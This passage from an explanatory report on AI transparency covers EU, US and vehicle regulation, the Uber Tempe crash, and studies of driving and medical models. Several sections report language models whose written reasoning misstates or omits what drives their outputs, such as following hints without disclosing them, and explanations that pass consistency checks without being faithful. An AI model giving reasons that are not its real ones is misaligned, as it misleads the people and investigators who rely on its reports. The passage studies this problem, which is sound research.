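- **Accuracy (Article 15).** Systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act gives no minimum figure.

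These articles mainly require documentation and evidence of performance. A black box with excellent instructions may or may not satisfy Article 13, because "interpret" could mean understanding what a score of 0.87 stands for or why a particular patient received it.

None of the three applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In general, a system already on the market when its duties start has to comply only if its maker significantly changes its design. A scan reader that a hospital buys in early 2028 could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

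The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A maker that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC will largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficient" transparency mean in practice. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft in August. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the delay only gave the EU more time.

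### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. If they ask, the organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's text.

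The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III. These include triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public health services, but not ordinary diagnosis. If an AI scan reader missed a patient's cancer, the patient would therefore have no right to an explanation under the article, even though the scan reader is high-risk. The law firm Steptoe notes that the article also excludes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

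The starting date is also confusing. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendment did not change it. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on Article 86 before then.

An older right, in the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), may prove more useful. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the agency's automated credit check.

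The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, since the customer couldn't understand it. The agency might instead give a counterfactual explanation, saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the agency's.

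The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. An organisation could satisfy much of Article 86 by describing how its staff used an AI's score, whereas the court's test concerns how the automated process reached the result. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, also published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

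The ruling's benefit to patients is less certain. A doctor usually makes the final decision, so it may not count as fully automated. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might cover a hospital risk score that doctors almost always follow, or a program that clears X-rays on its own. However, both rulings were about credit. Amendments to the GDPR were also still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

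### US rules for medical software

In the United States, a good explanation can exempt software from regulation. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision.
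4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that makers meet the fourth by describing in plain language how the program works, what data it uses and how they validated it. The revision relaxed other parts of the guidance. For instance, the FDA no longer intends to regulate a program just because it offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

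This arrangement lets explanation replace FDA review. A company whose program meets all four conditions doesn't have to prove to the FDA that the program works, on the assumption that clinicians will reject bad advice if they can see the basis for it. If they don't, the exemption has removed FDA review without providing another effective safeguard.

Software that reads medical scans can't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. Its makers generally need FDA authorisation and have to submit evidence of its performance, but they don't have to explain each output. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limits, and about its logic when that information is available.

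A separate US rule covers predictive tools that come with certified electronic health records. From January 2025, developers had to let users see 31 items of information about each tool, including what data they trained it on, how they tested its validity and fairness, and when people should not use it. The rule set no minimum score and left hospitals to judge the information themselves. To reduce the burden on developers, the health department proposed abolishing the requirement in December 2025.

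### Rules for automated driving

The AI Act's articles on transparency, oversight and accuracy don't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves AI in cars to the EU laws that require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex I* lists these laws in Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 86 isn't one of them. The Commission must, however, take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical-device law.

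Vehicle rules mostly regulate performance. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark. Manufacturers must submit safety documentation and pass tests. The car must record events such as when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, but it doesn't have to record why it braked or changed lanes.

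In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for a wider range of automated vehicles. It would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It would also require checks on how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach.

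National regulators differ more in how they check safety than in what they want to know. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government has said it will implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. In 2021 the road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which gives it evidence of performance only after a crash.

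| Rule | Explanation of single decisions | Documentation of the system | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Only information to help users interpret outputs | Yes | Yes, without a fixed minimum |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most Annex III uses | No | No |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Yes, for certain automated decisions | No | No |
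| FDA exemption for decision support | The clinician must be able to review the basis | Recommended | No |
| FDA authorisation of devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| FDA transparency principles (voluntary) | Logic, when available | Recommended | Recommended disclosure |
| US health-records rule (abolition proposed in 2025) | No | Yes | Disclosure of test results |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | No | Yes | Yes |
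| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | No | No | Crash reports only |

### When fairness and privacy conflict

A regulator can't demand as much as possible of every criterion, because some of them, such as fairness and privacy, can conflict. Suppose an AI system that reads scans misses the cancer in 100 of 1,000 patients (10%). If 900 of the 1,000 belong to an ethnic majority and 100 to a minority, it could be missing 72 cancers in the majority (8%) and 28 in the minority (28%). The hospital can discover this only if it knows each patient's ethnicity, which is among the data that EU privacy law protects most strictly.

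A tool can treat ethnic groups unfairly even when ethnicity is left out of its data. Starke and colleagues point to research in which models predicted patients' race from chest X-rays and mammograms, although human experts could not. The hospital, however, needs data on ethnicity to notice that the tool treats groups differently.

The EU has settled this conflict with a narrow exception. The AI Act already allowed makers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment extended this to makers of other AI and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission had wanted a looser test, but the Parliament and member states insisted that the use be strictly necessary. Organisations must also follow safeguards such as replacing names with codes and deleting the data afterwards.

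Privacy can also make it harder to build a fair model in the first place. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) defines privacy as a requirement that training give nearly the same result whether or not any one person's data is included. A standard way to make this exact, called differential privacy, is

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S),

where M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person, S is any set of possible models, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, one patient's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. For five patients the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the training data contains only five people from a small ethnic group, the model can learn very little that is specific to them, and it may do worse on their scans as a result.

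## Can the system's decisions be justified, and are its stated reasons the real ones?

Justifiability is the one criterion for a trusted system that an explanation can meet directly. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls a decision justifiable if someone can explain why the output was good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. The paper defines the term for AI in cars, but the definition works equally well for medicine. Traceability is more demanding, because an outside auditor must be able to follow the whole causal chain from input to output. Nobody can do that with a black box, but its decisions may still be justifiable.

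Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that what counts as "good" depends on the field and on the ethical framework the designers choose. A car that slows down for every pedestrian near the road does well if the aim is to protect pedestrians, but less well if the aim is to keep traffic moving.

### Justifications and causes

Suppose a hospital program recommends treating a woman with pneumonia at home. Her doctor can justify the advice because her oxygen level, blood pressure and breathing rate are normal, and the hospital's guidelines allow home treatment for such patients. A causal explanation would describe what made the program give this advice. Perhaps it rated her risk as low mainly because she has asthma, a fault researchers found in the pneumonia models of the 1990s. The advice may be right for her, but the program could give the same advice to another patient with asthma who needs intensive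 care.

Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a child standing at the kerb. Braking is justified because the child might run into the road. But if the car really braked because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, it may pass the next child at full speed.

A justification helps people judge one decision, while a causal explanation helps them predict what the system will do in other cases. Anyone who knows the facts and the relevant standard can write a justification, even without access to the system, so a hospital or car company can often find a respectable reason for a decision afterward.

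Patients, courts and crash investigators have reason to want both a justification for a system's decision and its real reasons for making it. A woman with pneumonia wants to know whether going home is sensible and whether the program used the right blood test. A court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether someone fell short of a reasonable standard of care and whether that failure caused the harm. Crash investigators look mainly for causes, to prevent the next crash, but they also have to judge whether the designers' reasons were good enough.

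### What it takes to contest a decision

To contest a decision, people have to know that a system played a part in it, what information it used and what standard the decision should have met. They also need to reach someone who can change the decision or compensate them. The woman with pneumonia might object that her record contains another patient's oxygen reading, but only if she knows what information the program used. Or she might accept the readings and argue that the guideline doesn't suit someone who lives alone, but for that she needs to know the justification for the decision.

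A passenger has no time to object before a car acts. Kuznietsov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that explanations could help by matching passengers' trust to what the car can do. That might keep someone out of an unsafe car, but it gives no remedy to a person the car has already injured. That person depends on the records that survive the crash and on people who can interpret them.

### The crash in Tempe

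On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

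| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Predicted movement | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
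| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away. It was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) and could have stopped in roughly 40 metres, even within the software's limits on braking. But the software failed to predict where she was going. It normally used an object's earlier positions to work out its path, but it discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it assumed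 that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

The software was deliberately designed to wait one second in an emergency, when avoiding a crash needed harder braking than its limits allowed, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber justified the delay by saying that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards a phone. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

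The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It did not accept the operator as an adequate safeguard, because Uber had done too little to keep operators attentive. The delay had a clear causal explanation and a stated justification, but the justification depended on the operator paying attention.

The car's log recorded that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but not what in the sensor data led to each classification. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, and a slight communication delay left it unclear whether it had also begun its planned slowdown for Herzberg before the operator grabbed the wheel. Investigators learned about the operator's phone use from a camera inside the car and from the phone's usage records, not from the driving software.

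According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 as part of the investigation into what would have prevented the crash. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber had changed several things at once, including how the software stored earlier positions and how it handled emergencies, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved Herzberg.

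The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on and nothing else changed. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. It is still more useful than Uber's test for identifying a cause, because it isolates the effect of one human decision.

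US law bars anyone from using an NTSB report on an accident as evidence in a civil claim for damages, and the agency does not assign fault. Injured people who sue have to establish what happened with other evidence.

### When the car writes its own reasons

Investigators could follow the Tempe log because Uber's software consisted of separate parts that passed each other labels such as "bicycle". Kuznietsov and colleagues note that people can trace errors more easily in modular systems like this than in a single network that turns camera images into a path. Some newer cars use single networks, and vision-language-action models seem to make errors easier to trace again by writing out reasons. A model might write "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" and then output a path. If the sentence really determines the path, investigators could use it as a log.

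Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene, changed the text and had the model produce a new path from the changed text and the same images. They made five kinds of change:

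- They rewrote the decision so that it called for a different manoeuvre, for example "nudge right" instead of "nudge left".
- They negated the decision with a fixed template, for example by replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene.
- They replaced the text with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They deleted the text.

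A model might react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ(s) = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path).

Here s is a scene and D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the difference of 0.6 metres counts as the effect of the change in meaning. For comparison, the researchers blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average effects in metres on two sets of recorded drives, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 events).

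| Model and test set | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Filler | Deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | 3.28 |

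AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was removed than when it called for a different manoeuvre. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, but its largest response was only about a fifth of its response to blanked cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the path are weakly coupled.

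Whether Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision only "weakly" affects its path depends partly on the comparison. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, whereas nudging left instead of right should move a car by only a metre or two. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.09 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is not trivial.

The experiment shows that the models' paths depend heavily on something other than the written reasons, so an investigator who had only the text could miss the cause of a crash. It doesn't show that the models drive badly, because responding weakly to false text may be good driving. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the way is clear", the car should still stop for the pedestrian it can see.

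### Removing the object that the model named

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that appeared in a model's stated reasons and ran the model again. If the stated reason for moving over was a stopped truck, for example, they removed the truck from the images, along with visible traces such as its shadow. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

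The new reasoning never described the erased object as still present, so the text responds to what the cameras show. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed almost the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

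The researchers counted how often each model went in its stated direction in unedited scenes. On DriveLM, AutoVLA ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The count may understate agreement on small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up further to the right. But it's hard to see how a passenger could use a statement of direction that is wrong about half the time.

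AutoVLA's text described its path well but had little influence on it, perhaps because the same images shaped both. Alpamayo-1.5's text influenced the path more but often gave the wrong direction. A person watching AutoVLA drive would find its explanations convincing and could not tell that the car hardly used them.

### Do the models understand causes?

A model can't state the real reason for its path if it can't tell which things in a scene matter. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models on 7,285 questions about causes in recorded street scenes. When a car drives through a green light, a pedestrian may be waiting beside the road and another car may be parked on the right. The light is a cause of what the car does now, the pedestrian would become one by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The questions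 cover such distinctions and what would have happened if something had been different.

The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Some of those low scores may reflect poor formatting, because the researchers marked any answer their software couldn't read as wrong. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with how closely the predicted paths matched those of human drivers (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA, for example, predicted paths best but came seventh on the questions. A sample of 13 models is small enough to miss a moderate correlation, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model that drives well also understands why.

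Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with text that prescribed conflicting manoeuvres, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change at all. Manalu and colleagues measured a larger response in the same model across 349 events, whereas Chembu and colleagues used a single scene. The single-scene test shows that the model can ignore its reasoning, but the larger study gives a better idea of how much it usually does.

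### Training reasons and actions to agree

Developers can try to remove the mismatch through training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to check a driving model for contradictions. It checks whether the description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for predicting accurate paths.

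On about 20,000 recorded situations from Germany, 61.4% of the model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning. The model's average path error was only slightly larger than that of the version rewarded only for accuracy, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 metres.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report amounts to about five images instead of three. All the models failed on most of the hazards.

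The gain in consistency is larger and more convincing, although Gemini, the AI model that labelled Pinocchio's training examples, also judged the final results. But an explanation can be consistent without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues show that a model whose path comes from its reasoning must pass the checks, provided the checks are accurate. A model could also pass by choosing its path in some other way and writing a matching explanation. Training may therefore make a car's statements about what it will do more accurate without making its stated reasons true.

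### Written reasons in medicine

Tests of AI in medicine use similar methods, mostly on exam questions. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details that a doctor would want to consider, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In one example, they asked the model Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model again chose acetazolamide, and its reasoning still discussed the acute form.

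A model may take account of a change to a question and still give the same answer, because that answer may still be right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the new detail. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of the changes neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer.

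This figure probably overstates the problem, because a doctor might not mention a patient's age either if it had no bearing on the right answer. The mountain sickness example is more worrying because the model's reasoning discussed a condition that was no longer in the question. Two other results also suggest that the reasoning text had little effect on the answers. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers damaged the reasoning, and when they asked for an answer without any. But the 11 models were mostly small and well behind the best systems of 2026. For three commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers could compare only the answers, which showed a similar pattern.

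Tests of commercial models have relied more on hints. The chatbots tested by Afolabi and colleagues often followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. Afolabi and colleagues also describe an earlier test, MedOmni-45° (2025), which used seven kinds of misleading or biasing cue. No model in that test performed strongly while both resisting the cues and disclosing them. However, when Afolabi and colleagues gave their chatbots example questions in which the correct answer was always option B, the pattern barely affected the chatbots' choices, so an explanation could be faithful without mentioning it.

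They also found that deleting a reasoning step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they interpret as a sign that the reasoning was unfaithful. This result is weaker than it sounds because each chatbot had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing.

None of this shows how the models behave on a ward. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in tests of clinical reasoning, and notes that Afolabi and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. The paper also found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal processing. Exam questions leave out much of what matters on a ward, where a patient's case unfolds over days and a doctor may read several notes by the same model.

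### Does failing a test prove that an explanation is unfaithful?

Some researchers think people read too much into such failures. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply to its central claim. According to the reply's title, written reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization", meaning that a model may leave out a hint and still accurately report other reasons it used. Suppose a colleague suggests lupus to a doctor, who then checks the patient's rash, joints and blood tests and makes that diagnosis. If the doctor's notes list only the findings, they are incomplete, but the findings could still be real reasons for the diagnosis.

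Deletion tests face a similar objection, because the remaining steps may be enough to support the answer. This could help explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, which tested 150 exam questions, found less faithful reasoning behind many correct answers. Manalu and colleagues accept that no single test fully settles whether reasoning is faithful, and that passing one proves no more than failing one.

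The objection is sound, but it doesn't account for every failure. Alpamayo-1.5's explanation gave one direction when its action went in another, and Llama's explanation covered acute mountain sickness after the question had changed to the chronic form. Those explanations were wrong about the action or the question itself. Failures on several different tests are also harder to dismiss than a failure on one.

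For someone contesting a decision, an incomplete explanation can be as harmful as a false one. If a model chose a treatment because an old note contained the wrong diagnosis, the patient needs to know about the note, even if the other reasons in the explanation are genuine. If car makers saved the sensor data, the exact version of the model and its random settings, investigators could rerun the final seconds before a crash, changing one thing at a time, instead of relying on written reasons.

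## Can explanations show whether a system is reliable?

A reliable system performs as expected wherever people use it, including in unusual conditions. It has to be accurate, and its stated confidence has to match how often it is right. It has to be robust, meaning that changes that shouldn't matter, such as a slightly darker X-ray, don't alter its output. It also has to work in places its training data didn't come from, such as another hospital or a city with different road markings. A system can do well on some of these requirements and badly on others, and explanations are more useful for checking some than others.

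### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a confidence of 90%. Suppose a model that reads scans gives a confidence of 90% on each of 50 cases and is right on 40 of them, or 80%. It is overconfident by ten percentage points. A doctor who trusts its confidence would expect five mistakes and get ten. Fifty cases is a small sample, but a well-calibrated model would make ten or more mistakes in only about one in 40 such batches.

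A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Its AUC depends only on the order of its predictions, so halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from some US hospital systems and tested them on others. They measured the calibration slope, which compares how fast the actual rate of disease rises with how fast the predicted risk rises and should be about 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. The lowest came from a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, and tested on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were.

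A heat map could not have shown this error, because measuring calibration requires comparing many predictions with what was actually wrong with the patients.

### The hospital as a misleading cue

Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease. If most X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, the network can predict pneumonia well by recognising the hospital. Test images from the same hospitals contain the same cue, so the network scores well on them too. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the husky classifier that relied on snow is a simple example.

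Zech and colleagues trained one of their networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so 0.931 overstated how well it recognised pneumonia even at the hospitals it was trained on.

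The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

These heat maps explained only part of the problem. They came from the network that identified hospitals, and the researchers inferred that the pneumonia networks could use the same cue. Covering the token wouldn't have helped much, because most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A third network could always distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards. The researchers looked through the images to learn why, and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were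 stored with black and white reversed.

The strongest evidence came from an experiment that used no explanations. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two systems, Mount Sinai and NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is hard to explain unless the network was recognising the hospital.

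### COVID-19 and the marker swap

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a sign of COVID-19. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

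This drop suggested that the networks were using misleading cues but didn't show which ones. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted left-right markers, and they also highlighted arrows and image edges. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

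The explanations suggested that the markers influenced the predictions, and DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using AI models in hospitals, because testing at outside hospitals can miss misleading cues that are present everywhere. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside data, it can use sex as a cue in both. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network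 that learned to use the tube as a cue might pass tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

This is a good argument for looking beyond test scores, but explanations aren't the only way to do that. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for a particular cue. Image sharpness and contrast could give away the answer in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but the networks detected no such cues in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Developers can also inspect the images before training, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a way to automate part of that work. But a heat map can point to a cue nobody suspected.

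Performance can also change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a network's AUC was 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a larger, more recent one, and considers changes in patients' age, immunisation and severity of illness as possible reasons. A heat map that explains the network's output for one X-ray can't show whether the patient population has changed in these ways.

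### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. Two other methods passed the test: the plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer and produces coarser maps.

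In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could memorise the labels but learn nothing useful. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map can't explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

The failing methods produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. This helps explain why people find such maps convincing, since a doctor would also look at the outline of a heart or a tumour. Methods that did respond to the randomisation can also mislead people. In maps made with integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.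 DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of this method, which makes their marker swap more important.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The paper still accepts that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues' result may therefore be too harsh on particular methods, but it is still a good reason to test a method before using it. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, which is much weaker than showing that it is faithful.

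Even a faithful heat map leaves out most of the network's reasoning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't explain how it uses that part. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Similarly, a map highlighting a spot on a lung would look much the same whether the network classified the spot as a tumour, a scar or a blood vessel.

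### Recent tests on medical scans

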